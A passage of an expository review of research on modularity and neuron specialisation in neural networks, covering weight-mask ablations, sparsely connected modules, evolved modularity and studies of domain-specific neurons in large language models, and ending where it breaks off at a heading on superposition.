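In the second experiment, the network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to return a + b and c + d, again keeping only the last two digits. Each sum had its own input and output units. An engineer would probably build one adder and use it twice. To let the MLP do the same, Csordás and colleagues gave it one pair at a time and set the other pair to zero. They gave the LSTM both pairs together in one version and one after the other in another. The table shows the accuracy after deleting the weights that each sum needs; guessing would score 1%.

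| Network | Deleted weights | Accuracy on a + b (%) | Accuracy on c + d (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | those for a + b | 20 | 94 |
| MLP | those for c + d | 92 | 21 |
| LSTM, both pairs together | those for a + b | 2 | 100 |
| LSTM, both pairs together | those for c + d | 99 | 2 |
| LSTM, one pair after the other | those for a + b | 4 | 96 |
| LSTM, one pair after the other | those for c + d | 99 | 3 |

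The two parts show a very clean double dissociation, yet they do the same thing, because the networks had learned addition twice. A double dissociation therefore shows that two parts work independently, but we need further evidence to show that they compute different things.

Some of this comes from the task, because the two sums use different input and output units and so can't share their first and last weights. Csordás and colleagues therefore repeated the test but spared the input and output connections that the whole task needs. Deleting only the hidden weights for a + b lowered accuracy on that sum to 7% in the MLP and to 16% in the LSTM that received both pairs together. Accuracy on the other sum was 62% in the MLP and 97% in the LSTM. So the hidden layers do contain separate adders, though they are less cleanly separated in the MLP. Ablation can also understate the role of the deleted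 weights, because other parts of the network may compensate for them. When the researchers left the input and output layers intact, the networks still got about 90% on the sum whose hidden weights they had deleted.

#### Why the networks did not reuse the adder

According to Csordás and colleagues, a well-organised network should use different weights for very different functions and the same weights whenever it repeats a function. They conclude that typical networks do the first to some degree but not the second.

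The two arithmetic experiments together suggest that the division of weights follows the input and output units more than the operation being computed. Addition and multiplication shared many weights when they used the same input and output units, whereas two additions that used different units shared few. A control experiment supports this interpretation. The researchers copied the input and output weights of one addition to the other, so that the hidden layers could not distinguish the two. The masks for the two sums then overlapped almost completely in the hidden layers, which shows that one adder was enough for both and that the method can detect sharing where it exists.

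Their explanation is that routing is difficult. To use one adder for both sums, a network must bring c and d to the adder in the same format as a and b, and then send the result to a different place. In an ordinary network, only the weights can move the numbers, and they also transform whatever they move. Learning a second adder is apparently easier than learning to carry c and d to the first one unchanged.

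An MLP also tended not to share weights between tasks when it was trained to classify handwritten digits eleven times, each time with the pixels scrambled in a new way. The researchers gave the network a new first layer each time, which was the only layer that had to change to undo the scrambling. The network still used mostly new weights in the later layers until it ran out of free ones. Sharing rose considerably when the researchers started training with a strong preference for the old weights. Small networks that struggle with a task share more weights than large ones, so duplicates are probably most common in networks with spare capacity.

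Csordás and colleagues also found this kind of duplication in a toy language task, which pairs commands such as "jump twice" with a sequence of moves. They trained an LSTM and a small transformer on the whole task, then trained masks on a subset of commands in which "jump" occurred only by itself, while other verbs occurred in all combinations. If the networks had one general mechanism for "twice", the masks would have kept it, because the other verbs needed it. But the masked networks did badly on commands that combined "jump" with other words, and the mask had removed almost half of the LSTM's output weights for the jumping move. The networks seem to have stored part of the rule separately for each verb.

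Image classifiers looked more modular under this method than they did when Hod and colleagues removed clusters of units. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on CIFAR-10 photographs with one class left out, so that the mask would drop the weights that only this class needed. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 percentage points in a small CNN and by almost 100 in a ResNet with 110 layers, while accuracy on the other classes barely fell. Without these weights, the small CNN often misclassified airplanes as birds or ships, perhaps because all three tend to appear against blue. However, the test is biased towards this outcome, because every answer of "airplane" is an error in a dataset without airplanes. Training therefore favours masks that disable airplane recognition, even if other classes use some of the same weights.

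### How weak the links must be

Csordás and colleagues let training decide how the network was connected. Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman instead fixed the connections in advance, to see how weak the links between two halves of a network must be before the halves do different jobs. They first described the experiment in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021). *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), the final journal version, uses smaller networks and adds two measures and many more conditions.

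The network consists of two recurrent modules with n units each. Every unit is connected to every other unit in its module, but only a fraction p of the n² possible connections exists in each direction between the modules. Each module receives an image of one handwritten digit. The network has to name one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether they have the same parity (odd or even). The task therefore suits a division of labour in which each module recognises its own digit and passes one bit, the digit's parity, to the other.

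Their measure of structural modularity is Q, the share of connections that lie inside modules minus the share one would expect if the connections were placed at random. There are 2n² connections inside the two modules and 2pn² between them, so the share inside is 1/(1 + p). For two equal modules the expected share is one half, which gives

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)).

Q is 0 if every possible connection exists and 0.5 if there are none between the modules. If all connections are equally strong, Q also determines how often the random steps that Filan and colleagues used to score clusters leave a module. The probability is p/(1 + p), which is 50% for a fully connected network. A Q of 0.35 corresponds to a p of about 0.18, so a step leaves its module only 15% of the time.

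#### Measuring what each half does

In 2021, Béna and Goodman used modules of 100 units and applied three measures to them. For the first, they passed each module's output through five units and retrained only the last weights to see how well the module could identify each digit. For the second, they used the masks of Csordás and colleagues to find the 5% of weights that best recognise one digit, then counted how many lay in each module. The third compared a module's activations on pairs of examples in which one digit stayed the same and the other varied. If a module handles only its own digit, its activations should hardly change when the other digit does.

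At Q = 0.35, all three measures showed little or no specialisation, although more than four fifths of the possible connections between the modules were missing. Two of the measures began to rise only above Q = 0.49, where fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction were present. The measure based on masks rose earlier, but only slightly until Q reached about 0.4.

The 2025 version has 25 units in each module and uses different measures for two of the three tests. In the probing test, Béna and Goodman freeze the trained network and train a separate network to read each digit from the activations of a single module. In the ablation test, they train a reader on both modules together, then blank one module and record which digit the reader can no longer name. They keep the correlation test but correct for how similar the module's activations are on average.

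Each test gives each module a score for each digit, from 0 (no link) to 1. A module's specialisation is its score for the first digit minus its score for the second, and the network's score is half the difference between the two modules' specialisations. For example, if module 1 scores 0.9 on the first digit and 0.3 on the second, its specialisation is 0.6. If module 2 scores 0.2 and 0.9, its specialisation is −0.7, and the network's score is (0.6 + 0.7)/2 = 0.65. If both modules scored 1 on both digits, the network's score would be 0.

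Even above Q = 0.4, all three tests showed only weak specialisation. With 25 units per module, a Q of 0.4 leaves about 70 connections in each direction between the modules. The task needs only one bit to cross, but training does not discourage the modules from exchanging more, so each can receive a good deal of information about the other's digit. Modules with clear boundaries in the wiring can therefore have almost no division of labour.

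#### What pushed the modules to specialise

The modules specialised more when there were very few connections between them or very few units within them. In networks where both modules saw both digits, module size mattered most, because a module specialised when it was too small to recognise two digits by itself. Specialisation almost disappeared when the two digits were strongly correlated, because one digit could then be mostly predicted from the other.

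Specialisation also depended on how the network reached its answer. When each module produced its own answer and the more confident one won, one module often made all the decisions while the other supplied it with information. Béna and Goodman's measures count this as low specialisation because the deciding module has information about both digits, but the two researchers point out that one could equally call it a division of labour. Anyone looking for subagents would be more interested in this arrangement than in two separate digit readers, but none of the three tests would detect it.

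Specialisation also changed from one step to the next. When the modules had many connections between them, specialisation collapsed as soon as they began to communicate. When the pictures were noisy, so that every step brought new information, it kept falling. In another version the digits appeared at random times, and a module whose own digit had not yet appeared began to specialise in the other module's digit. Simon's nearly decomposable systems are similar, in that their parts behave independently only in the short run. A part of a network might have its own function for a few steps and lose it once signals from other parts arrive.

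Béna and Goodman acknowledge that their networks are tiny and that the task needs only one bit of communication, which could be why specialisation required such extreme sparsity. They also looked only at the two halves they had built, so they would have missed a specialised group of units spread over both. They note that lesion studies, including double dissociations, can mislead when they damage one part at a time.

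A recent paper, *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, supports their main result. In it, recurrent networks that had to store two independent items in memory developed units that responded to both, unless training penalised information shared by two chosen groups of units. With the penalty, the groups specialised in function before the connections became modular.

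### When training or evolution produces modules

A task with separate parts does not by itself make a network modular, so something else in the process must favour modules. Biologists studied what favours modules in evolution before the question came up for trained networks. They used simulations that change networks at random and keep the ones that perform best. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* summarises this work and reports that a constant goal usually leads to networks without modules. Even a network that starts out modular soon gains connections that improve its performance but blur the boundaries between its modules.

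Kashtan and Alon (2005) found that networks evolved modules when the goal changed repeatedly but every new goal was built from the same subproblems. The networks evolved a module for each subproblem, so after each change evolution only had to rewire the links between modules. They suggested that the changes drive the population towards a region where good solutions to all the goals lie close together, and that this region seems to consist of modular networks. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically, and used it to suggest why evolution is faster under such goals.

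According to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, the effect appears only when the goal changes at certain rates, and some kinds of network don't show it at all. It is also unclear how to design neural network training problems whose goals vary in this way.

#### Paying for connections

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) found that modular networks can evolve under a constant goal if connections are penalised. They evolved small networks to decide whether a row of eight pixels contained an object in each half. Some populations were selected for accuracy alone. In others, selection also favoured short connections a quarter of the time.

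After 25,000 generations, the networks penalized for their connections had a median Q of 0.42, compared with 0.18 for the others. Clune and colleagues then split each network into the two groups that gave the highest Q. The left and right pixels fell into different groups in 56% of trials with the penalty and in none without it. In 39% of trials with the penalty, the network also had one unit whose output perfectly matched the answer to the left question and another whose output did the same for the right.

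The modular networks were more accurate and adapted faster. When the task changed so that an object in either half was enough, they adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the other networks. However, Clune and colleagues also found perfect networks with almost no modularity, so selection for accuracy alone does not favor modules. The connection cost also raised Q, though by less, on a problem that depended on all eight pixels at once. Modular wiring can therefore be a side effect of keeping the connection cost low, even when the problem has no corresponding parts.

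#### Which combinations occur in the data

*Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory that predicts from the training data whether each unit in a network will specialise in one variable or store a mixture. The theory covers networks that have to store several variables in units whose activations can't be negative, while keeping the activations and weights as small as possible.

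Take two uncorrelated variables, s₁ and s₂, that both average zero. A mixed unit has the activation w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b, where b must be just large enough to keep the activation from going below zero. The alternative is two specialised units, with activations w₁s₁ + b₁ and w₂s₂ + b₂. The energy cost is the average squared activation. When one writes it out for both designs, the terms that contain the variables are the same and cancel, so only the constants matter. The mixed unit is cheaper if

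b² < b₁² + b₂².

Suppose both weights are 1 and both variables range from −1 to 1. The specialised units each need a constant of 1, for a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If both variables are ever −1 at once, the mixed unit needs a constant of 2, for a penalty of 4, so specialising is better. But if the variables are never very low together, and their sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed unit needs a constant of only 1.2, for a penalty of 1.44, and mixing is better.

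Whether units specialise therefore depends on which combinations of the variables' extreme values occur, not on whether the variables are statistically independent. If every combination of extremes occurs, the units specialise even when the variables are correlated. For linear networks, Dorrell and colleagues prove an exact condition for specialisation, and they show a dataset in which removing a single example turns specialised units into mixed ones.

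They also tested the idea on nonlinear networks. In one task, an image had a single bright pixel, and the network had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. When all combinations occurred equally often, each hidden unit specialised in region or in position. Leaving out the extreme combinations produced mixed units, but leaving out those along the diagonal did not. The units specialised only under the limits on activations and weights. Ordinary networks often have non-negative activations and a penalty on large weights, but usually no penalty on activations, so the theory may describe them only loosely. The theory also makes the idealised assumption that the network stores the variables perfectly. If some error is allowed, very rare combinations stop mattering.

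Another of their experiments is more directly about goals. A recurrent network moved through simulated rooms and had to keep track of its own position and its displacement from a reward. When rewards lay at random places in some of the rooms, separate units encoded position and reward. When every room had its reward in one of the same two places, the same units encoded both. Whether the network had distinct units for the location of the reward therefore depended on the training environment.

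Dorrell and colleagues warn that classifying units by what they respond to can be misleading. They trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit encoded one object. An observer who knew of only two objects would have concluded that the units for the third encoded a mix of those two, because the third object's position partly predicted theirs. A unit in a trained network may likewise seem to serve two functions because it serves a third that nobody tested for.

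## Specialised neurons in large language models

Dorrell and colleagues knew in advance which variables their networks had to store. Nobody has a list of the variables that a large language model has to store, which learns grammar, arithmetic, Chinese and much else from the same text. Researchers therefore choose abilities that already have names, and look for neurons that serve one of them and not the others.

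Two studies seem to disagree about how specialised neurons are. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found that language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning depend on largely different neurons. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, found neurons reserved for individual languages and for computer code, but none for academic subjects such as biomedicine. Both studies count only the neurons in the MLPs of the transformer blocks.

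### Neurons that change the answer

Han and colleagues took their four domains from neuroscience, where each corresponds to a network of regions in the human brain. They collected 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. They acknowledge that some of the assignments to domains are educated guesses, because many of the tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner. The six models have between 24 and 123 billion weights.

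Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". To find out whether a neuron matters here, one could run the model on the first prompt, give the neuron the activation it has on the second, and see whether the model's preference shifts towards "is". This takes a separate run for every neuron, and even the smallest of the six models has 1.3 million. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

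1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the activation of every neuron.
2. Do the same with the alternative prompt.
3. Take the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is", and compute how fast this difference changes as each neuron's activation changes. This rate is the gradient, and a single backward pass through the network gives it for all neurons.
4. For each neuron i, multiply the change in activation by the gradient:

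attributionᵢ = (zᵢ(original) − zᵢ(alternative)) × gradientᵢ.

If a neuron has an activation of 3 on "keys" and 1 on "key", and its gradient is 0.2, its attribution is 0.4. Changing its activation from 3 to 1 should then lower the preference for "are" by about 0.4. A neuron that detects plurals but has no influence on the verb has a gradient of zero, so its attribution is zero. The method treats the effect as proportional to the change in activation, so the estimate can be wrong when the change is large. Han and colleagues add up each neuron's attributions over all the pairs in a task and keep the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive totals, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

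#### How many neurons the tasks share

The overlap between two tasks (neurons on both lists divided by neurons on either) averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. With lists of 1,000 neurons, these overlaps correspond to about 230 and 58 shared neurons. Two random lists would share about one, so even tasks from different domains overlap much more than expected by chance.

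| Domain | Overlap within the domain (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain (points) | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Two tasks in the same domain share less than a quarter of their selected neurons, and two language tasks share only about 18%. If one module handled the whole domain, the tasks should select nearly the same neurons. Noise in the ranking could explain some of the difference. Csordás and colleagues reported how far their masks for the same task overlapped, but Han and colleagues do not report this for their lists of neurons, so it is hard to say how high the overlap between tasks could have been.

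The average also includes both near-duplicate tasks, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words, and tasks as different as syllogisms and list indexing. Overlap between pairs of tasks is not enough to establish whether all the tasks in a domain share any neurons. The eight language tasks might share a core of neurons, which would be a candidate for a language module, or the shared neurons might differ from pair to pair.

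Han and colleagues also used an algorithm to sort the tasks into four groups by overlap. The groups came close to the four domains, with an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the tasks fall into families, but this doesn't show that the neurons fall into four parts. The difference between overlap within domains and overlap between them also depends on how many neurons one counts. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. Longer lists overlap more in any case, but Han and colleagues think that the neurons further down the ranking are also less specialised.

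#### What ablation did

To test the neurons directly, Han and colleagues ran the model on one task while changing the activations of the neurons listed for another. They set these neurons to the activations they would have had on the alternative prompt for the task being run. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points if the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points if they did not. (Averaged model by model, the figures are 23.5 and 2.7.) Formal reasoning strongly affects the 25.9-point average because its 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. If the four domains counted equally, the same-domain drop would be about 19 points.

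Language shows the clearest double dissociation. Ablating its neurons lowered accuracy in the other domains by half a point, and ablating the other domains' neurons lowered accuracy on language tasks by 0.4 points. The evidence is much weaker for social reasoning. Ablating its own neurons lowered accuracy on social tasks by 7.9 points, and ablating the neurons of other domains lowered it by 3.7, a difference that was not statistically significant.

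These losses overstate how much the models depend on the neurons, because the replacement values carry information about the wrong answer. In the example with the keys, the neurons take the values that go with a single key. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with zeros and with average activations instead. The loss within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 points to 6.2 with zeros and 8.0 with averages. In physical reasoning it shrank from 14.9 points to 3.7 with zeros and 1.8 with averages. The damage was still selective, since scores in other domains fell by at most 0.7 points. But the model kept most of its performance in both domains without these neurons.

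In another demonstration, Han and colleagues set the top 5% of neurons for a domain to zero and asked the same model how heat affects a rubber band. Without the language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. Without the physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. The demonstration is vivid but covers only one question.

#### Whether the prompts produce the pattern

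The tasks in a domain have similar wording, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt template, so the overlap might reflect the text of the prompts rather than the reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this by running GPT-2, an old model with 124 million weights, on all 46 tasks. It got both prompts of a pair right 77% of the time on language, but only 3% to 9% of the time in the three reasoning domains, where guessing would score 25%. In those domains, it usually preferred the same answer to both prompts.

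In GPT-2, the overlaps separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. When Han and colleagues left out the language tasks, the overlap within domains was only 1.6 times the overlap between domains, a barely detectable difference. The prompts alone therefore do not produce the pattern. However, attributions mean little for tasks a model cannot do, so this control cannot show that a model needs separate neurons to reason well.

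A more direct control compared the neuron overlaps with the similarity of the prompts. Grouping the tasks by how similar a separate language model judged their meanings to be agreed with the four domains at 0.39, half the figure for grouping them by neurons. Two tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict, but this extra overlap was about a third as large when the separate model judged similarity as when simpler measures of wording were used. So some of the apparent specialisation probably comes from what the prompts are about.

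### Neurons that are active in one domain

Armstrong and colleagues, at the University of Houston, studied the smaller models Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, whose names give their size in billions of weights. Together these have 939,008 neurons. The study asks how active each neuron is in each domain, without estimating its effect on the answer. If M is a neuron's average absolute activation on the texts of a domain, its share for domain d is

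share(d) = M(d) / (M(1) + M(2) + M(3) + M(4)).

A neuron that is equally active in all four domains has a share of 0.25 in each. A neuron with average activations of 7, 1, 1 and 1 has a share of 0.7 in the first. Armstrong and colleagues count a neuron as selective if its highest share is above 0.60. For ablation, they take the 2% of neurons with the highest share for a domain, set their activations to zero, and subtract the damage done by removing the same number of random neurons from the resulting damage.

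In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) criticise earlier studies that used a similar method. A few neurons have activations up to twenty times as large as others in their layer, so a method that selects by activation tends to pick them, and setting them to zero severely damages the model's performance on any task. Armstrong and colleagues reduce this risk by excluding the 0.1% most active neurons, and their comparison with random neurons also helps.

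#### Academic subjects

The first set of domains consisted of multiple-choice questions on quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. None of the 939,008 neurons had a share above 0.60, and 99% had a share below 0.39. Yet a simple classifier using the model's activations identified the subject of a question more than 85% of the time. The classifier adds up the activations of many units, so the subject may correspond to a direction in activation space even though no neuron is dedicated to it.

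Armstrong and colleagues' description of the damage matrices for subjects as flat is somewhat too strong. On a scale from 0 to 1, ablating a subject's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 0.12 to 0.18 on that subject and 0.03 to 0.08 on the others, depending on the model. The damage to the matching subject was up to 2.4 times the damage to the others, which is close to some of the ratios that Han and colleagues found for social reasoning. However, the matrices lack a consistent pattern. For example, removing the neurons chosen for elementary science lowered accuracy on all four subjects.

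#### Languages and code

The second set was English, Spanish and Chinese text and Python code, and the damage fell almost entirely on the matching domain. Armstrong and colleagues measured damage by how improbable real text is under the model, in nats per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A rise of one nat divides the probability the model gives the actual next token by about 2.7.

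| Model | Neurons with a share above 0.60 (%) | Average damage to the matching domain (nats) | Average damage to the other domains (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.14 | 1.82 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84 | 3.37 | +0.006 |

The 3.37-nat increase in loss in Mistral-7B means the model gave the right token roughly 29 times less probability. Removing its Chinese neurons had the largest effect, adding 8.58 nats of loss on Chinese text and only 0.013 on English.

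Armstrong and colleagues summarise such results as ratios of up to 595 to 1, but these ratios are unreliable. The denominator is the average damage to other domains, which in Mistral-7B is 0.006 nats. Another 0.006 nats of damage would halve the ratio but hardly matter to anyone using the model. In the other two models the denominator is negative, because removing another domain's neurons did slightly less harm than removing random ones, so a ratio makes no sense. Subtracting the damage to other domains instead is more stable and gives 1.83, 2.25 and 3.36 nats.

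The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how much of the maximum damage comes from removing the 2% of neurons. Its list of contributions gives about 94% across all languages and models, while its results section gives an average of 72%. The lower figure is more plausible. For Chinese in Mistral-7B, removing 2% of the neurons did 92% as much damage as removing 20%, but this was among the most concentrated cases, and the damage to English built up more slowly in every model. Either figure supports the broader point that a small share of neurons accounts for most of the damage.

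The lists for different languages overlapped by at most 0.3%. This is only weak evidence for separate modules, because the selection rule makes overlap unlikely. A neuron's four shares add up to 1, so it cannot have a very high share for two languages. The lists for academic subjects also overlapped by at most 1.6%, even though those neurons did not form functional modules.

#### Code neurons and word problems

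Armstrong and colleagues tested whether the neurons do anything beyond their own kind of text by having each model solve 150 school mathematics problems written in English. The table shows the percentage each model got right.

| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
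| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Removing the code neurons lowered scores by 16 to 24 points more than removing random ones did. With 150 questions, each score has a standard error of about four points, which explains how Qwen could do better after losing random neurons. The effect of removing the code neurons is much larger than this error, and only Llama also lost ten points or more without the English or the Chinese neurons. The result fits Han and colleagues' finding that mathematics and code share neurons, but it does not show that the code neurons do the reasoning. Programs are full of digits and operators, so these neurons may just help the model handle numbers.

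*On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2025) seems to suggest the opposite. In it, a classifier trained to distinguish sentences from bare sums by the model's activations classified word problems as language at every layer. Both results can be true, because a word problem's overall pattern of activations may resemble that of language while the answer depends on a few neurons that the model also uses for code.

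#### Modules built from shared activity

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, also select neurons by activity, but do not choose the domains beforehand. They record how strongly each neuron responds to each of many prompts, adjust for differences in scale between neurons, and then sort neurons and prompts into matching groups. Their algorithm moves one neuron or one prompt at a time to raise the product of two quantities. One is the average activation of the neurons on the prompts in their own group. The other rewards groups of similar size. For K groups in which group k contains nₖ pairs of a neuron and a prompt, it equals

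K / (1/n₁ + … + 1/n_K).

Two groups with 100 pairs each score 100, while groups with 199 pairs and 1 pair score about 2. Without this term, the algorithm could produce one huge group and several tiny ones.

In three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, the groups had recognisable themes such as programming, mathematics and writing. A simple classifier using the average activity of 15 groups identified the category of a prompt 82% of the time in the largest model, compared with 79% for groups found by a standard clustering method. But the groups are separate because the method puts every neuron into exactly one group, and the researchers choose how many groups there are. With 10 there was one group for writing, and with 20 there were three, for creative, formal and professional writing. Yu and colleagues report no ablation of these groups in their main experiments. Their result shows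 that neurons differ in which topics activate them most, but not that the model uses the groups as separate parts.

### Why the two studies differ

Han and colleagues' domains all involve English text or symbols, so they are more like Armstrong and colleagues' academic subjects than like their languages. That is where the results conflict. The studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Han and colleagues | Armstrong and colleagues |
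|---|---|---|
| Models | Six, with 24 to 123 billion weights | Three, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights |
| Domains | Language and three kinds of reasoning | Four academic subjects; three languages and code |
| Neurons selected | 0.1% per task, by estimated effect on the answer | 2% per domain, by share of average activation |
| Replacement in the main ablation | Activations that go with the wrong answer | Zero |

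The selection method probably matters most. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 when an object in a physics question floats, −2 when it sinks, and 2 throughout every history question. Its average absolute activation is 2 in both subjects, so by Armstrong and colleagues' measure it has no preference. Attribution patching would find a difference of 4 between the two versions of the physics question and, if the answer depended on the neuron, would rank it high for physics. Conversely, a neuron that is active on all Chinese text, regardless of content, would have a high share for Chinese, but its attribution would be zero because its activation would be the same for two versions of a Chinese question.

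Armstrong and colleagues look for neurons that are mostly active in one domain, while Han and colleagues look for neurons that carry the deciding information in a particular task. A model could easily have the second kind of neuron for physical reasoning without the first. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-based methods may find neurons that theirs misses.

Model size could also matter, since a small model may reason too poorly for its neurons to have specialised. GPT-2's results are consistent with this, but GPT-2 could not do the reasoning tasks at all. Across Han and colleagues' six models, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap between domains did not rise steadily with size. It was 3.5 in the smallest model, 5.9 in one with 32 billion weights, and 4.3 in the largest, Mistral-Large. Neither study covers current frontier systems, and Mistral-Large dates from July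 2024.

#### The same kind of selection in smaller models

A study by Hanna and colleagues helps to separate these explanations. They also selected parts of the model by their effect on the answer, but used models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They compared formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject or forming the plural of an invented word, with functional tasks, such as recalling a capital city or keeping track of which box holds an apple. For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between components that is enough to do it. They ranked the connections with a refined version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts, then added connections until the circuit recovered 85% of the model's performance.

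The circuits hardly separated the two kinds of task. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, and 0.11 both between two functional tasks and between a formal and a functional one. Every circuit contained all of the model's MLPs, which Hanna and colleagues describe as a backbone. The ratio of 0.15 to 0.11 is about 1.4, the same ratio Han and colleagues found when they widened their lists to the top 5% of neurons. The comparison is rough, because one study counts connections and the other counts neurons, but it suggests that the fourfold contrast between domains is limited to the few most influential neurons, and that a set of components large enough to do a task alone is much less specialised.

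Hanna and colleagues got a clearer separation when they tested whether the circuit for one task could perform another. They ran the model on the second task, but gave every connection outside the first task's circuit the activations it would have on the altered prompt. If m is the performance of the whole model, m₀ its performance on the altered prompt, and m_C the performance that the circuit achieves, the score is

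(m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀).

A score of 1 means the circuit does the task as well as the whole model. The median score was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional tasks, but only 0.01 and 0.05 between formal and functional tasks. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by these scores, the formal tasks formed one cluster. Still, a circuit for one formal task typically recovers only about a tenth of the performance on another, so the formal tasks seem related but don't seem to depend on one shared mechanism.

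### Whether the training data explains the specialisation

Armstrong and colleagues propose that a model develops specialised neurons only for kinds of text that use different tokens. Chinese text consists mostly of tokens that rarely occur in English text, so each training step on Chinese adjusts weights that are useful for Chinese and leaves many of those used for English unchanged. After billions of tokens, the two languages have their own neurons. Biology and physics questions, however, use mostly the same English tokens, so training on them adjusts the same weights.

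The neurons' positions fit this account. Those for Spanish and Chinese were concentrated in the last layers, where the model prepares its next-token prediction, while those for English and code were spread evenly across the layers. Csordás and colleagues had likewise found that weights in small networks were divided more by input and output units than by operation.

The code neurons fit less well. Performance on the mathematics problems, which were in English, depended more on neurons selected for code than on neurons selected for English. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that Llama's Chinese neurons matter for mathematics because its training data contained a lot of Chinese mathematics, but they only presume that it did. Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba develops, probably saw more Chinese mathematics than Llama, yet it lost only 1.3 points without its Chinese neurons. Testing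 the explanation would require varying the training data while keeping the model the same, which no experiment in the paper does.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, provide evidence against the strict version, in which only tokens matter. They extracted circuits from five models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. The circuits for working out 2 * 1 + 3 and for writing the same expression in words were not especially similar. But the circuits for calculating with digits and with number words were similar, although both the questions and the answers used different tokens. The circuits seem to depend on what the model has to do with the tokens as well as on the tokens.

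Kisako and colleagues also compared two kinds of parsing. In one task, the model had to identify which part of 6 + 2 * 5 to calculate first. In the other, it had to find the head word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. Linguists have long pointed out that arithmetic expressions and sentences have similar structures, but the circuit for each task could not do the other.

Han and colleagues instead propose that specialisation stops abilities from interfering with each other. Predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel may require grammar, logic, a sense of people's motives and some physics at once. If the same neurons handled everything, the computations would disturb one another, and training on one ability would damage the others. On this view, abilities can use separate neurons even when they always appear in the same English text, which would be impossible under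 the strict token-level account. Han and colleagues did not test this explanation by training either. They only point out that training does not penalise the number of active neurons in these models, so specialisation cannot be a way to save energy, as it may be in brains.

Two circuits that share few connections may still not be independent. Kisako and colleagues found pairs of tasks with little overlap in which one circuit could partly perform the other's task. They suspect that a small number of heavily used connections support several tasks, so that counting shared connections understates how much the tasks have in common. The normalised scores for transfer between tasks can also mislead, because a small denominator, m − m₀, makes a trivial effect look large, as with the ratio of 595 to 1. Kisako and colleagues therefore recommend reading them together with the raw scores.

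## Neurons that serve several functions, and functions separated by direction

Armstrong and colleagues could tell the subject of a question from a language model's activations, although no neuron was reserved for any subject. A network can hold information this way partly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Researchers who looked for images that strongly excite neurons of this kind found only cats and cars. If the neuron were responding to something cats and cars share, such as sleekness, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets.

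Polysemantic units seem to be common. According to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half the variation in activity for only 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, less than 2%. Some of the others may follow no simple pattern. But the post takes the view that every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic models has found polysemantic ones.

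### Storing more features than there are units

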